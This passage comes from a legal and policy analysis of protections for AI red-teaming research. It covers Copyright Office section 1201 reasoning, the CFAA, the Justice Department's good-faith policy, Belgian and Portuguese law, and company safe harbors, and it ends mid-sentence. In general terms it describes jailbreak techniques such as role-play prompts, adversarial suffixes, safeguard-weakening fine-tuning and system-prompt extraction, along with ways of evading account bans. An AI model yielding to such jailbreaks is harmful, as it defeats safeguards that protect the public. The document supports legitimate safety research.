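Her second reason was that the research probably didn't involve circumvention. The supporters had named accounts, rate limits and safeguards as possible access controls.

### New accounts

Perlmutter agreed that a login system is a classic access control. A researcher who broke in through a back door could violate section 1201 and other laws. But the supporters were describing people who signed up knowing that they would break the terms of service, or who opened another account after a ban. At the hearing, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council gave the example of a researcher testing for discrimination who loses her account and signs up again with a new username and email address, and perhaps a new credit card and internet address.

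In each case the researcher enters a valid username and password. Most federal district courts to consider the question had held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission to use them. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a leading example, a company sued a competitor that had entered its online service with a password issued to someone else. The court held that the competitor had not bypassed the password system in its "gatekeeping capacity", since the system had accepted a genuine password, as designed. Perlmutter applied this reasoning to AI accounts, though she noted that she was not approving the conduct.

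NTIA, the agency that the Register must consult, reached the same conclusion in a September 2024 letter, which the U.S. Copyright Office has published. It pointed out that otherwise anyone suspended from an online service could violate section 1201 by opening a new account. Because the law has criminal penalties, an ordinary dispute between a website and a user might then become a criminal matter.

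### Rate limits

A rate limit stops a user who sends too many requests in a short time. The Hacking Policy Council said researchers got around such limits by opening more accounts, changing their internet address, or using "backoff", which means waiting longer after each error before trying again. Perlmutter thought backoff was closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it. OpenAI showed customers how to do it, with sample code in its documentation.

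The Register of Copyrights also doubted that rate limits are access controls, since they require people to refrain from something rather than to apply something, such as a password, to get in. NTIA added that a rate limit takes effect only after someone has been using the program.

Changing internet addresses was a harder case, and Perlmutter had little evidence about it. She relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a website had blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court rejected a section 1201 claim because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

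### Safeguards and jailbreak prompts

Most of the research in the record involved safeguards meant to stop a model from producing harmful content. Perlmutter divided them into three groups. External filters check the user's input and the model's answers. Hidden instructions, often called a system prompt, tell the model how to behave. Alignment training changes the model itself to make it less likely to produce objectionable text.

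She concluded that none of these controls access to a work, because a user does not have to apply any information or process to get past them. Anyone can type an ordinary request and receive an answer, and an almost endless variety of prompts will pass the filters. The boundary between blocked and allowed prompts was also vague. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. In a test of 200 requests to another system, the safeguards blocked 97 to 99% of the harmful requests and 2 to 5% of the helpful ones.

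A jailbreak changes what a chatbot writes, but someone who is already talking to the chatbot has access to the program. This supports the argument better than the failure rates do, since a lock can be an access control even if it often fails. The organizations that license DVD copy protection made the same point about access when they opposed the exemption, saying that getting past a guardrail "does not provide any more or less access to the underlying copyrighted work".

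Even if safeguards were access controls, Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them. In earlier rulemakings, "jailbreaking" had meant getting into a phone's operating system to install or remove software, whereas a jailbreak prompt is only text. She cited a study by Gelei Deng and colleagues in which a chatbot refused a question about malware but answered it within a role-playing conversation. She wrote that the prompt may defeat the purpose of the safeguard, but she found no evidence that the system processed it differently from any other prompt. If the operator punishes the user, it does so under its terms of service.

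She thought the random-looking text that Zou and colleagues added to prompts came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that it qualified either. She also rejected a claim based on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. Researchers had shown that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer didn't intend it to, so the safeguards were unlikely to count as an effective control.

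Perlmutter limited all these findings to the evidence before her, with phrases such as "as described in the record". Her conclusions about prompts would not cover someone who bypassed a safeguard in a way that nobody had described to her, such as by breaking into the operator's servers and switching off a filter.

### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA recommended granting the exemption. It disagreed with Perlmutter mainly about jailbreaks, at least some of which it thought would probably count as circumvention. Its example was a system prompt, which an operator writes and copyright may protect. If the operator has trained its model not to reveal the prompt, a researcher who extracts it with a jailbreak has bypassed a measure that restricted access to a copyrighted work.

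The system prompt example avoids the main weakness in the supporters' case, because the safeguard does block the user's access to a specific work. Perlmutter acknowledged the example but answered only that jailbreaking, as the record described it, was unlikely to be circumvention. She gave no separate reason for system prompts, so researchers who extract them have less reassurance than those who extract other things.

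If NTIA is right, the copyright risk has little to do with how dangerous the results are. Getting a chatbot to reveal its operator's hidden instructions could violate section 1201, even if those instructions are mundane. Using the same kind of prompt to learn how to make a poison might not, because that safeguard doesn't protect a copyrighted work.

NTIA's own draft of the exemption omitted the requirement that researchers use a lawfully acquired device or have the operator's authorization, because most of this research had no authorization. The draft otherwise kept the supporters' definition, so it too had no rule on dangerous output.

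As a fallback, NTIA proposed reading the security exemption to cover some of this research. It argued that a biased or harmful output might be a "security flaw or vulnerability", so fixing it would improve security or safety. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. She added that the exemption would hardly help, because it requires authorization to work on other people's systems. The Office therefore did not decide whether a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon has a security flaw.

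### The evidence that researchers were afraid

The two offices also disagreed about how much section 1201 deterred researchers. More than 350 researchers and professionals had said in an open letter that fear of suspension and legal reprisal was discouraging independent testing. NTIA accepted this and similar statements. It also argued that breaking a user agreement may carry a much lower penalty than violating section 1201, so the copyright risk could deter people who would accept the risk of breaking a contract.

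Perlmutter wanted examples of research that section 1201 had stopped. Deng and colleagues had run only a small experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu limited their requests and suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. But they did not say that US copyright law had influenced them, and they reported no trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, had opened two more accounts and finished his project. Perlmutter found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim over the new accounts.

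The supporters objected that the Office had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as evidence in earlier rulemakings. In 2015, for instance, the then-Register had accepted testimony that researchers were avoiding certain devices. Perlmutter agreed that such evidence was not strictly necessary, but she gave its absence weight because she doubted that a section 1201 claim against this research could succeed. The researchers in 2015 had an obvious reason to worry because they were circumventing actual access controls.

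This reasoning has a weakness, because people may drop a project when they cannot tell whether the law forbids it, even if a court would eventually clear them. NTIA thought this uncertainty burdened research and urged the Office to resolve it one way or the other. Perlmutter answered that an exemption could make matters worse, because exempting research that section 1201 probably did not cover would imply that anyone doing the same things outside the exemption was breaking the law.

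### Her reservations about an exemption

Perlmutter said NTIA's version of the exemption would have troubled her if she had needed to go further. Past exemptions were for people using works and devices they had obtained or accessed lawfully, but NTIA's version was mainly for people using other companies' servers without any legal right to do so. She called this a "dramatic expansion". She would also have had to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to operators. Running a large AI model is expensive, and she thought heavy use by testers might affect operators' ability to offer free or cheap services.

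She did not explain what she meant by abuse. The word could include people who claim to be researchers to obtain dangerous material, but the costs she then described fall on companies. Even her reservations therefore do not indicate how she would have dealt with a tester who obtained a weapon recipe without costing anyone much.

### What researchers gained

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasons for the denial "actually good news". The Hacking Policy Council had listed measures and asked the Office to say clearly if they fell outside section 1201, and Perlmutter largely did. A researcher accused of circumvention for opening a second account or writing a jailbreak prompt can now cite the government's analysis.

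This interpretation of the statute is in some ways better than an exemption, because it has no expiry date or conditions. But it also protects people regardless of their motives. If a jailbreak prompt is not circumvention, section 1201 does not forbid either a scientist or a poisoner from using one, and a court applying the section has no reason to ask whether they acted in good faith.

The Register's interpretation also gives researchers less security than an exemption would, because an exemption is a regulation they can rely on in court, while a judge may disagree with her reading of the statute. Perlmutter often wrote that something was "unlikely" or did not "appear" to be circumvention, and the password decisions she relied on came mostly from district courts, which do not bind one another. Another court might decide the system prompt example differently.

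The decision did not stop companies from closing testers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) still applies. On the day before the hearing, HackerOne asked the Justice Department for a separate policy to protect good-faith AI red teaming from prosecution (*Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, 2024). Testers would have needed such a policy even if the Copyright Office had granted everything the supporters wanted.

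The Office did not reject the research itself. Its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the denial was not a statement about the policy behind the proposal, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that she also said disagreement with NTIA was "not necessarily new".

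### Why hazardous findings never came up for decision

The Office writes conditions when it grants an exemption. In 2015, researchers clearly had to circumvent access controls, so the Register had to decide how they could do it safely. In 2024, Perlmutter concluded that researchers probably had no access controls to circumvent, so there was no exemption for her to attach conditions to.

The supporters gave her little reason to discuss dangerous output. Their draft had no clause on it, even though they had cited child abuse material as something a test might produce. Many of their arguments were about bias, where publishing a result seldom helps anyone do serious harm. The opponents were mainly worried about piracy and the breadth of the proposal.

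If the Register of Copyrights had recommended the exemption, she could have added a condition on storing or publishing dangerous results. But the condition would have been part of a copyright regulation, so a tester who broke it would have lost a defense against a copyright claim, a penalty poorly suited to publishing instructions for making a weapon.

### The 2027 rulemaking

Perlmutter suggested that Congress might want to act and that other agencies might have the authority to help. She also invited researchers to return in the next rulemaking if they could show that section 1201 was hampering AI research. The most useful new evidence would show that a company had threatened a tester under section 1201, or that someone had abandoned a study because of it. A detailed account of research on system prompts might also help, since the two offices disagreed about that research.

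The next rulemaking is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026. On October 28 the Office published a notice grouping the requests it will consider into ten classes. Its overview names only Class 8, on repairing software-controlled products; the notice lists the rest. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to file evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Replies are due on March 22.

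The Register intends to recommend readopting every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, whose opponents raised enough objections to require a full review. If the Librarian agrees, the security research exemption will continue until October 2030.

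## Computer crime law in the United States and Europe

If the Copyright Office is right that a jailbreak prompt is not circumvention, testers have more to fear from computer intrusion laws than from copyright law. Intrusion laws generally make it a crime to access a computer without permission, even for a good reason. Good-faith rules protect some people who would otherwise be guilty, so a tester who has not broken the underlying law doesn't have to meet the rules' conditions. Someone typing prompts into a chatbot from their own account therefore needs that protection only if they have accessed something without permission.

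### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. Its broadest provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. The provision covers nearly every computer connected to the internet. A first offense usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime.

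Outsiders access a computer without authorization, while insiders exceed authorized access if they use their permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". For decades, courts disagreed about whether people lost this entitlement by breaking a rule about how they could use the computer, such as an employer's policy or a website's terms of service.

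The act also lets people sue if a violation causes them damage or loss. They must usually show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion, or show that the violation threatened public health or safety. A hazardous finding might therefore help an AI company bring a civil claim, but the company would still have to prove that the tester's access was unauthorized and caused it damage or loss.

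### Terms of service in *Sandvig* and *Van Buren*

AI companies' terms typically forbid requests for weapon instructions and attempts to get around safeguards. If breaking such terms made access unauthorized, almost any uninvited jailbreak of a hosted model could be a federal crime.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) concerned research much like an AI bias test. Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to create fictitious accounts on hiring websites to learn whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to rule that the government could not prosecute them. Judge John Bates dismissed the case as moot because he concluded that their plan would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) at all. He reasoned that terms of service are often long and changeable,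 so they give people poor notice of what is criminal. He added that treating a breach as a crime would let private companies write criminal law, making each website "its own criminal jurisdiction".

Other courts do not have to follow Bates, but the Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, used his own login to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database after a man cooperating with the FBI offered him about $5,000. Police rules allowed searches only for law enforcement purposes, and a jury convicted Van Buren of exceeding his authorized access.

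The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It held that people exceed authorized access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so his corrupt motive did not make his access a CFAA violation. The majority also warned that the government's reading would have criminalized a huge amount of ordinary computer use.

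The court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contract terms can too. A term that forbids asking a chatbot about weapons restricts how someone uses access they already have, as the police rules did, but a term that forbids opening a certain folder looks more like a closed gate, even if the folder has no password. The ruling also applies to civil claims, because they depend on the same definition.

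### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department revised its instructions to federal prosecutors. In its announcement, the department described this as its first direction not to charge good-faith security research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* called it the formal adoption of a longstanding informal position. The policy still stands in 2026. It appears in *9-48.000*, a section of the department's manual for prosecutors that in May 2026 still listed its last update as May 2022.

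Much of the policy concerns access, a question that comes before good faith. Prosecutors can charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if "computer code or configuration" divides the computer into areas; contracts or terms of service alone are not enough. The defendant must have been allowed into some areas and "unconditionally prohibited" from others, and must have entered a forbidden area knowing the facts that made the access unauthorized.

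Prosecutors may not bring such a case solely because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the public. The department gives the example of fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is close to what the researchers in *Sandvig* had planned. It also rejects the theory that a breach automatically ends a user's permission. But if the operator expressly revokes permission, for instance in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the user receives and understands, the department considers any later access unauthorized.

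If access was unauthorized, prosecutors then weigh eight further factors. The last is that they should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct "consisted of, and the defendant intended, good-faith security research". This tests both what the person did and what they meant to do. The definition, which the department took from the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation, differs in some ways from the copyright exemption:

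- It covers "online services" as well as devices, and does not require the operator's authorization. A policy on unauthorized access would be little use to researchers if it did.
- The researcher must work in a "manner" designed to avoid harm, where the exemption refers to an "environment". "Manner" more naturally includes precautions with a dangerous answer, such as not leaving it on a shared drive.
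- It leaves out the clause about facilitating copyright infringement.

The department excludes people who look for security holes in order to extort the owner, even if they call it research. A tester who obtained a dangerous recipe and demanded money to keep it private would be excluded. The policy doesn't mention rewards that a company offers voluntarily.

Prosecutors also consider the harm from any "related disclosure and use of information", along with public health, national security and the risk of bodily harm, all of which could count against someone with a hazardous finding. The policy therefore covers results that are dangerous in themselves, which the copyright exemption does not. But the policy treats danger only as a reason to prosecute and gives no guidance on how a careful tester should store or publish such a result.

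The policy creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress. It does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws. It also does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warned researchers.

The Justice Department's internal procedures give researchers some protection. Before charging anyone under the CFAA, a prosecutor must consult the department's computer crime section, which supported the AI exemption in 2024. If that section recommends against a charge of exceeding authorized access, the prosecutor needs approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring it.

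### Prompts sent through a valid account

Suppose a tester signs up for a chatbot whose terms forbid questions about weapons, then uses a jailbreak to get instructions for making a nerve agent. Under the Justice Department's policy, this is probably not unauthorized access. The operator gave her an account, and breaking the terms did not automatically end her permission to use it. It is also hard to identify a forbidden area of the computer that she entered, because the chemistry information is spread through the model's parameters and she is using the same program as someone asking for a recipe.

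A prosecutor could argue that a safety filter is computer code that separates permitted answers from forbidden ones. The filter's failure would not defeat this argument, because the department does not require a barrier to be effective. But chatbots often refuse a question in one conversation and answer it in another, depending on the wording, so it would be odd to describe the answer as an area from which users are "unconditionally prohibited". *Van Buren* was about a database and gives courts little guidance on such filters.

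Her later use of the instructions does not make the access unauthorized. Under the policy, prosecutors must show more than that someone "subsequently misused information or services" that they were allowed to obtain. Posting the instructions online may violate some other law, but it does not strengthen a CFAA charge based on access. The CFAA treats a careful scientist and a would-be poisoner alike here, as section 1201 does on the Copyright Office's interpretation.

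Some other tests carry more legal risk. A hidden system prompt is more like a file the operator has closed to users, so extracting one could count as exceeding authorized access. The case for a violation is stronger if the model is connected to other customers' documents and the tester manipulates it into retrieving them. The U.S. Justice Department expressly allows charges against people who have their own account on a service but get into someone else's.

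Another part of the CFAA forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands, whether or not the sender was authorized to access it. A tester who deliberately overloaded an operator's servers could violate it. An ordinary jailbreak changes the answers in one conversation and does not disrupt the service for other users.

Copyright law and computer crime law differ most in how they treat a tester who opens a new account after a ban. In copyright cases, most courts have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. Under the CFAA, liability depends mainly on permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaching a website's terms could not establish liability on its own. But it found that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even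 though Facebook users had agreed to let it use their accounts. A tester who returns under a new email address after a clear written ban is in a similar position, while one whose account stops working without explanation has a better argument that nobody expressly revoked her permission.

The banned tester would need the policy's good-faith protection, and her first difficulty would be showing that she was testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Testing whether the chatbot leaks other people's data would clearly qualify, but if she was testing whether it explains nerve agents, a prosecutor might call that a safety problem rather than a security flaw. HackerOne asked for a separate policy on AI red teaming in 2024 to remove this doubt, but the section on the CFAA still did not mention AI in May 2026.

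The CFAA does not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer, because she needs nobody's permission to access that machine. This is true however dangerous the model's output is.

### Conditions written into law in Belgium and Portugal

Belgium and Portugal have put their good-faith conditions into legislation, so a researcher who meets them can raise them in court. Since February 15, 2023, Belgium has protected well-intentioned hackers even without the consent of the organization they test, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). Belgium first included this protection in a whistleblower law, then revised it in the act adopting NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive. That act took effect on October 18, 2024. The revised protection covers only certain computer and communications offenses, so it doesn't excuse someone who breaks into a building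 to reach a server, as Chambers noted.

Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 also implements NIS2. The government published it on December 4, 2025, and it took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*. The decree-law changed the country's cybercrime law to exempt certain acts in the public interest of cybersecurity.

The table lists both countries' conditions. The Belgian conditions come from guidance by the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority that receives researchers' reports. The Portuguese quotations come from an English version of the Presidency of the Council of Ministers' *Draft Law No PL 298/XXIV/2024* (January 2025). *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025), a HackerOne post, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describe much the same conditions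 in the enacted decree.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To act "without fraudulent intent or intent to harm" | To act with the "sole intention of identifying the existence of vulnerabilities", and to contribute to security by disclosing them |
| Payment | No attempt to make money from the finding, unless the parties agreed on a reward beforehand | No intention of obtaining "an economic advantage", apart from normal professional pay |
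| Proportionality | Nothing beyond what is "necessary and proportionate" to verify and report the flaw | Action "proportionate to its purposes and strictly limited by them" |
| Notice | A short report within 24 hours and a full one within 72, both to the organization and the national authority | Notice to the system's owner and the holder of any personal data obtained "immediately after", and to the national cybersecurity authority "without undue delay" |
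| Deletion | "Within a reasonable timeframe after the report" | Within 10 days of the fix |
| Publication | Only with the national authority's agreement | Secrecy during the procedure; the draft names nobody who can permit publication |

The accounts of the Portuguese decree differ on which public body receives reports. Infosecurity Magazine names the data protection regulator, while Woolslayer names the cybersecurity authority, as the draft does.

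Both countries rule out denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft, malware and social engineering. The Portuguese draft defines social engineering as deceiving the managers or users of a system. A tester who tricks a chatbot with a role-playing story deceives neither, so this ban would not cover an ordinary jailbreak.

Belgium also requires researchers to get a written agreement before testing the systems of certain bodies, including the police, the intelligence services and some nuclear sites. The Belgian authority reviews whether researchers have met the conditions, but only prosecutors and courts can make the final decision.

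### Dangerous output under the European conditions

These laws may apply to jailbreaks more readily than the American policy does. Both laws define a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law's definition of a cyber threat includes actions that could harm "other persons" besides a system's users. A tester could therefore argue that a chatbot that explains how to make a poison has a vulnerability, even if the victim never used the chatbot.

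The proportionality rule gives researchers some guidance on what to collect. The Belgian authority tells them not to go further if they can demonstrate a flaw on a small scale. In a jailbreak test, that might mean stopping once the model has clearly begun to help, before it gives a complete recipe. The rule is harder to apply to studies that measure how often safeguards fail, such as Maple and colleagues' benchmark, because one successful jailbreak does not give a failure rate.

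The Portuguese draft comes closest to a rule about danger to the public. The tester must avoid any harmful effect, direct or indirect, on the affected organization or "on any third party". Under this clause, a tester could lose her protection if she published a working recipe and somebody then used it. But the draft excludes harm that would very probably have resulted from the flaw anyway, so she might argue that the chatbot was already giving the recipe to anyone who knew how to ask.

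Deletion rules written for stolen data work less well for a model's answers. The Portuguese draft covers "computer data communicated to the owner" or to the authority, which could include a dangerous answer attached to a report. The ten-day deadline for deletion starts only once someone has fixed the flaw, so a tester could keep the answer for years if the operator did nothing. With an open-weight model, the ten days might never start, because nobody can fix the copies already released. Belgium's deadline runs from the report, which would suit this case better. The Belgian authority also requires secure storage if the researcher needs to keep the data longer.

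The notice rules are written as if one organization were responsible for the flaw. Belgium requires a separate report to each affected organization, and the full report must include precise steps for reproducing the problem. A tester whose jailbreak works on five companies' chatbots would have to send a working attack to all five within 72 hours of discovering the flaw in each. This gives every company a chance to respond, but it creates five more copies of a dangerous method. The authority encourages testers to encrypt and password-protect the reports they send it.

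Belgium restricts publication more tightly than the American policy or the Portuguese draft. Without the authority's consent, researchers may not identify the organization, the vulnerable system or the specific flaw in their report, or reveal how to exploit the flaw. They can still discuss types of flaw in general terms. Someone testing an AI system can therefore report that a certain kind of jailbreak exists, but needs consent to publish the method or to say that a particular model fails.

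When a researcher asks to publish, the authority considers how severe the flaw is, how easily others could find and use it, and whether the organization has fixed it. If 90 days pass without a decision, the researcher may assume the authority has no objection.

These rules are poorly suited to a model's output. The authority's restriction covers information about a system and its weaknesses, which does not include a nerve agent recipe. Under its guidance, the danger that would justify refusing publication is a public security risk to information systems. The list of factors is open-ended, so officials could also consider a chemical danger, but they would need help from specialists in another field.

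### When the European conditions apply

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium notes in its FAQ that researchers who commit no crime do not necessarily need the legal protection. A tester who has not accessed a system unlawfully therefore does not need to meet the 24-hour deadline or get permission to publish.

Belgian criminal law has long treated outsiders and authorized users differently. An outsider who knowingly enters a system without permission commits an offense whatever the motive. An authorized user who exceeds their access commits one only if they act with fraudulent intent or to cause harm. A well-meaning tester with a valid account should therefore be guilty of neither offense, even if a court thought her jailbreak exceeded her access. Because intent is part of the definition of the offense for account holders, this protection does not depend on the conditions about notice or publication.

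Portugal's offense of unlawful access also depends on permission, either from the law or from whoever has rights over the system. A tester with a valid account has permission to enter, but an operator could argue that this permission did not cover jailbreaks. The new exemption does not resolve that argument, since it only excuses acts that would otherwise be crimes. To be safe, a tester could meet all the exemption's conditions anyway, but would then have to report immediately and keep the finding secret during the procedure.

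Both laws have geographic limits. The Belgian procedure applies to products and systems located in Belgium, and does not protect researchers against other countries' laws. If a tester in Brussels sends prompts to a chatbot running on servers in Virginia, the Belgian procedure may not protect her, and she would need to consider the CFAA.

### The United Kingdom's promised defense

The United Kingdom has promised security researchers a similar defense but has not yet enacted one. Its Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no general exception for research. On December 3, 2025, Dan Jarvis, then security minister, said the government was looking at a defense that would protect researchers "as long as they meet certain safeguards", but he did not specify the safeguards.

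Members of Parliament debated a research defense in February 2026, when a committee was considering a cybersecurity bill. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservative opposition, proposed requiring the government to review, within a year of the bill becoming law, whether such a defense was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the UK government's legislative plans, included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a planned National Security Bill. The government's stated aim, quoted in DLA Piper's *UK The King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026), was to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". Security Boulevard's *UK Moves to Shield Security Researchers in Cybercrime Law Overhaul* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the reform would include a formal defense, and expected the bill to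 reach Parliament later that year.

In *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign, which has lobbied for reform for years, called the announcement "a genuine turning point" but wanted a defense that covered both vulnerability research and work on tracking attackers. Some security experts feared that the planned protection would help only a very small share of researchers, according to The Mainstream's *UK cybercrime law reform proposals face criticism from security experts*. The UK government has dealt separately with authorized testing of whether AI models can produce child abuse imagery.

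The same reforms would create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict people they consider a continuing threat, even before there are grounds to prosecute. Officials expect to introduce the orders in late 2027 or early 2028, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026). Because the orders are civil measures, a defense that applied only to criminal charges might not protect a researcher from one.

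British law leaves more doubt than *Van Buren* does about whether a tester with a valid account has authorized access. Under the Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this test to an American Express employee who was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her but had opened others. It held that permission to see some data did not extend to similar data elsewhere in the system. A chatbot operator could argue that it consents to ordinary conversations but not to jailbreaks. The tester could answer that she used the same program as every other customer and opened nobody else's data.

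If the operator won that argument, the danger of the result could make the offense much more serious. Section 3ZA of the act covers unauthorized acts that cause or risk serious damage, if the person intends the damage or is reckless about it. Prosecutors have rarely used it. Poireault reported that the case against two men sentenced in July 2026 for hacking London's transport authority was only the second to end in conviction under the section. To convict a tester who posted a working weapon recipe, prosecutors would have to show that her unauthorized act on the computer, and not just the later posting, had created the risk.

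## Safe harbors offered by AI companies and testing platforms

A tester who has broken no computer crime law can still lose her account or be sued over the terms of service. An AI company can rule out both in advance with a safe harbor, a promise not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions. Software companies have long made such promises to security researchers, and in 2024 a group of academics asked AI companies to promise more.

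### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer legal and technical safe harbors. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its published rules. It would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbade the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

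Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended over good-faith work. It could not restrict a study on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. The academics pointed out that bans discourage honest researchers from looking for weaknesses that malicious users already exploit.

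Both promises would cover attempts to get forbidden output, as long as the research was legal. Colleagues had told the academics that researchers unsure about reprisals were choosing milder subjects, such as harmless prompts instead of dangerous ones, and text instead of images. If so, the most hazardous outputs get the least outside scrutiny. This evidence comes from informal conversations, and the academics acknowledged that it leaves out anyone who had avoided the field. They also found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn companies before publishing, and whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all.

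### Who would judge good faith

Many companies' existing safe harbor promises let the company alone decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered ending that sole control the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. A researcher sued by a company could then defend her conduct in court.

A court has months to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, but a company can ban an account in seconds. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" therefore suggests two ways to involve outsiders in decisions about researchers' access. Before the work starts, a university, nonprofit or government program could decide who gets access. Each would have its own traceable access keys and would answer for any misuse by the researchers it approved. The University of Michigan had already acted as such an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's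 social media data. Alternatively, a researcher could appeal after a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of about 30 days.

An appendix to the proposal combines advance registration with review after an account is flagged. A researcher would register her study beforehand, giving her affiliation, her timetable and the forbidden topics she planned to explore. If the company's systems flagged her account, staff could compare her prompts with the registration. They would also consider whether she belonged to a recognized institution and whether she had broken the company's disclosure policy, for instance by publishing a flaw without first warning the company. The company could suspend anyone who had not registered.

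Registration helps to tell a scientist from a poisoner, because the scientist can show that she described her plan beforehand. But asking about her institution makes protection depend partly on who she is, which the academics otherwise wanted to avoid. Their group included Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned. The paper lists no institution for him, so he might have had trouble qualifying under the group's proposal.

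The appendix also leaves the handling of dangerous answers to the company's disclosure policy. A researcher who registered a study of chemical weapons and then left the model's answers on an open server would break the rules only if that policy covered storage.

### Company policies in 2024 and 2025

As part of their proposal, Longpre and colleagues surveyed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere as they stood in early 2024. The policies have since changed. No company protected the full range of good-faith testing. When they published an open letter on the proposal, Longpre and colleagues noted that safe harbors at Anthropic and Meta covered only security research, and that both companies kept what their policies called "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. OpenAI had just extended its safe harbor to some academic research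 on model safety, after reading a draft of the paper. The survey found evidence of an appeals process for banned users only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models, but researchers had to report any forbidden output immediately and could use it only to document the attack responsibly. Posting a complete weapon recipe would probably not have counted as responsible documentation. Cohere gave this permission without promising not to sue.

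The open letter, published in March 2024 with more than 350 signatures, contrasted AI with ordinary software, where company safe harbors, established disclosure policies and the Justice Department gave researchers some protection. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Several months after the letter, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) judged in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that few had kept this promise.

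In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues at Stanford and other universities reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Their finding rests mainly on the 2024 survey, so it is not independent confirmation. They also noted that since that survey, Anthropic had started paying for new jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous subjects, and OpenAI had added "model issues research" to its safe harbor. They thought it was still unclear how much testing these policies protected.

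### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne has made the most detailed attempt to write a standard promise for AI testing. On January 20, 2026, it announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that without further guidance from the Justice Department, industry had to lay the groundwork itself.

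HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* adapts the Justice Department's definition of good faith. It covers "accessing or using" an AI system, which includes only typing prompts. It drops the word "solely", so a tester with mixed motives can qualify. It also covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a tester does not have to show that a chatbot that will explain nerve agents has a security flaw. It keeps the requirements to avoid harm and to use the results primarily for safety or security.

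A company that adopts the statement makes three promises to people who meet this definition:

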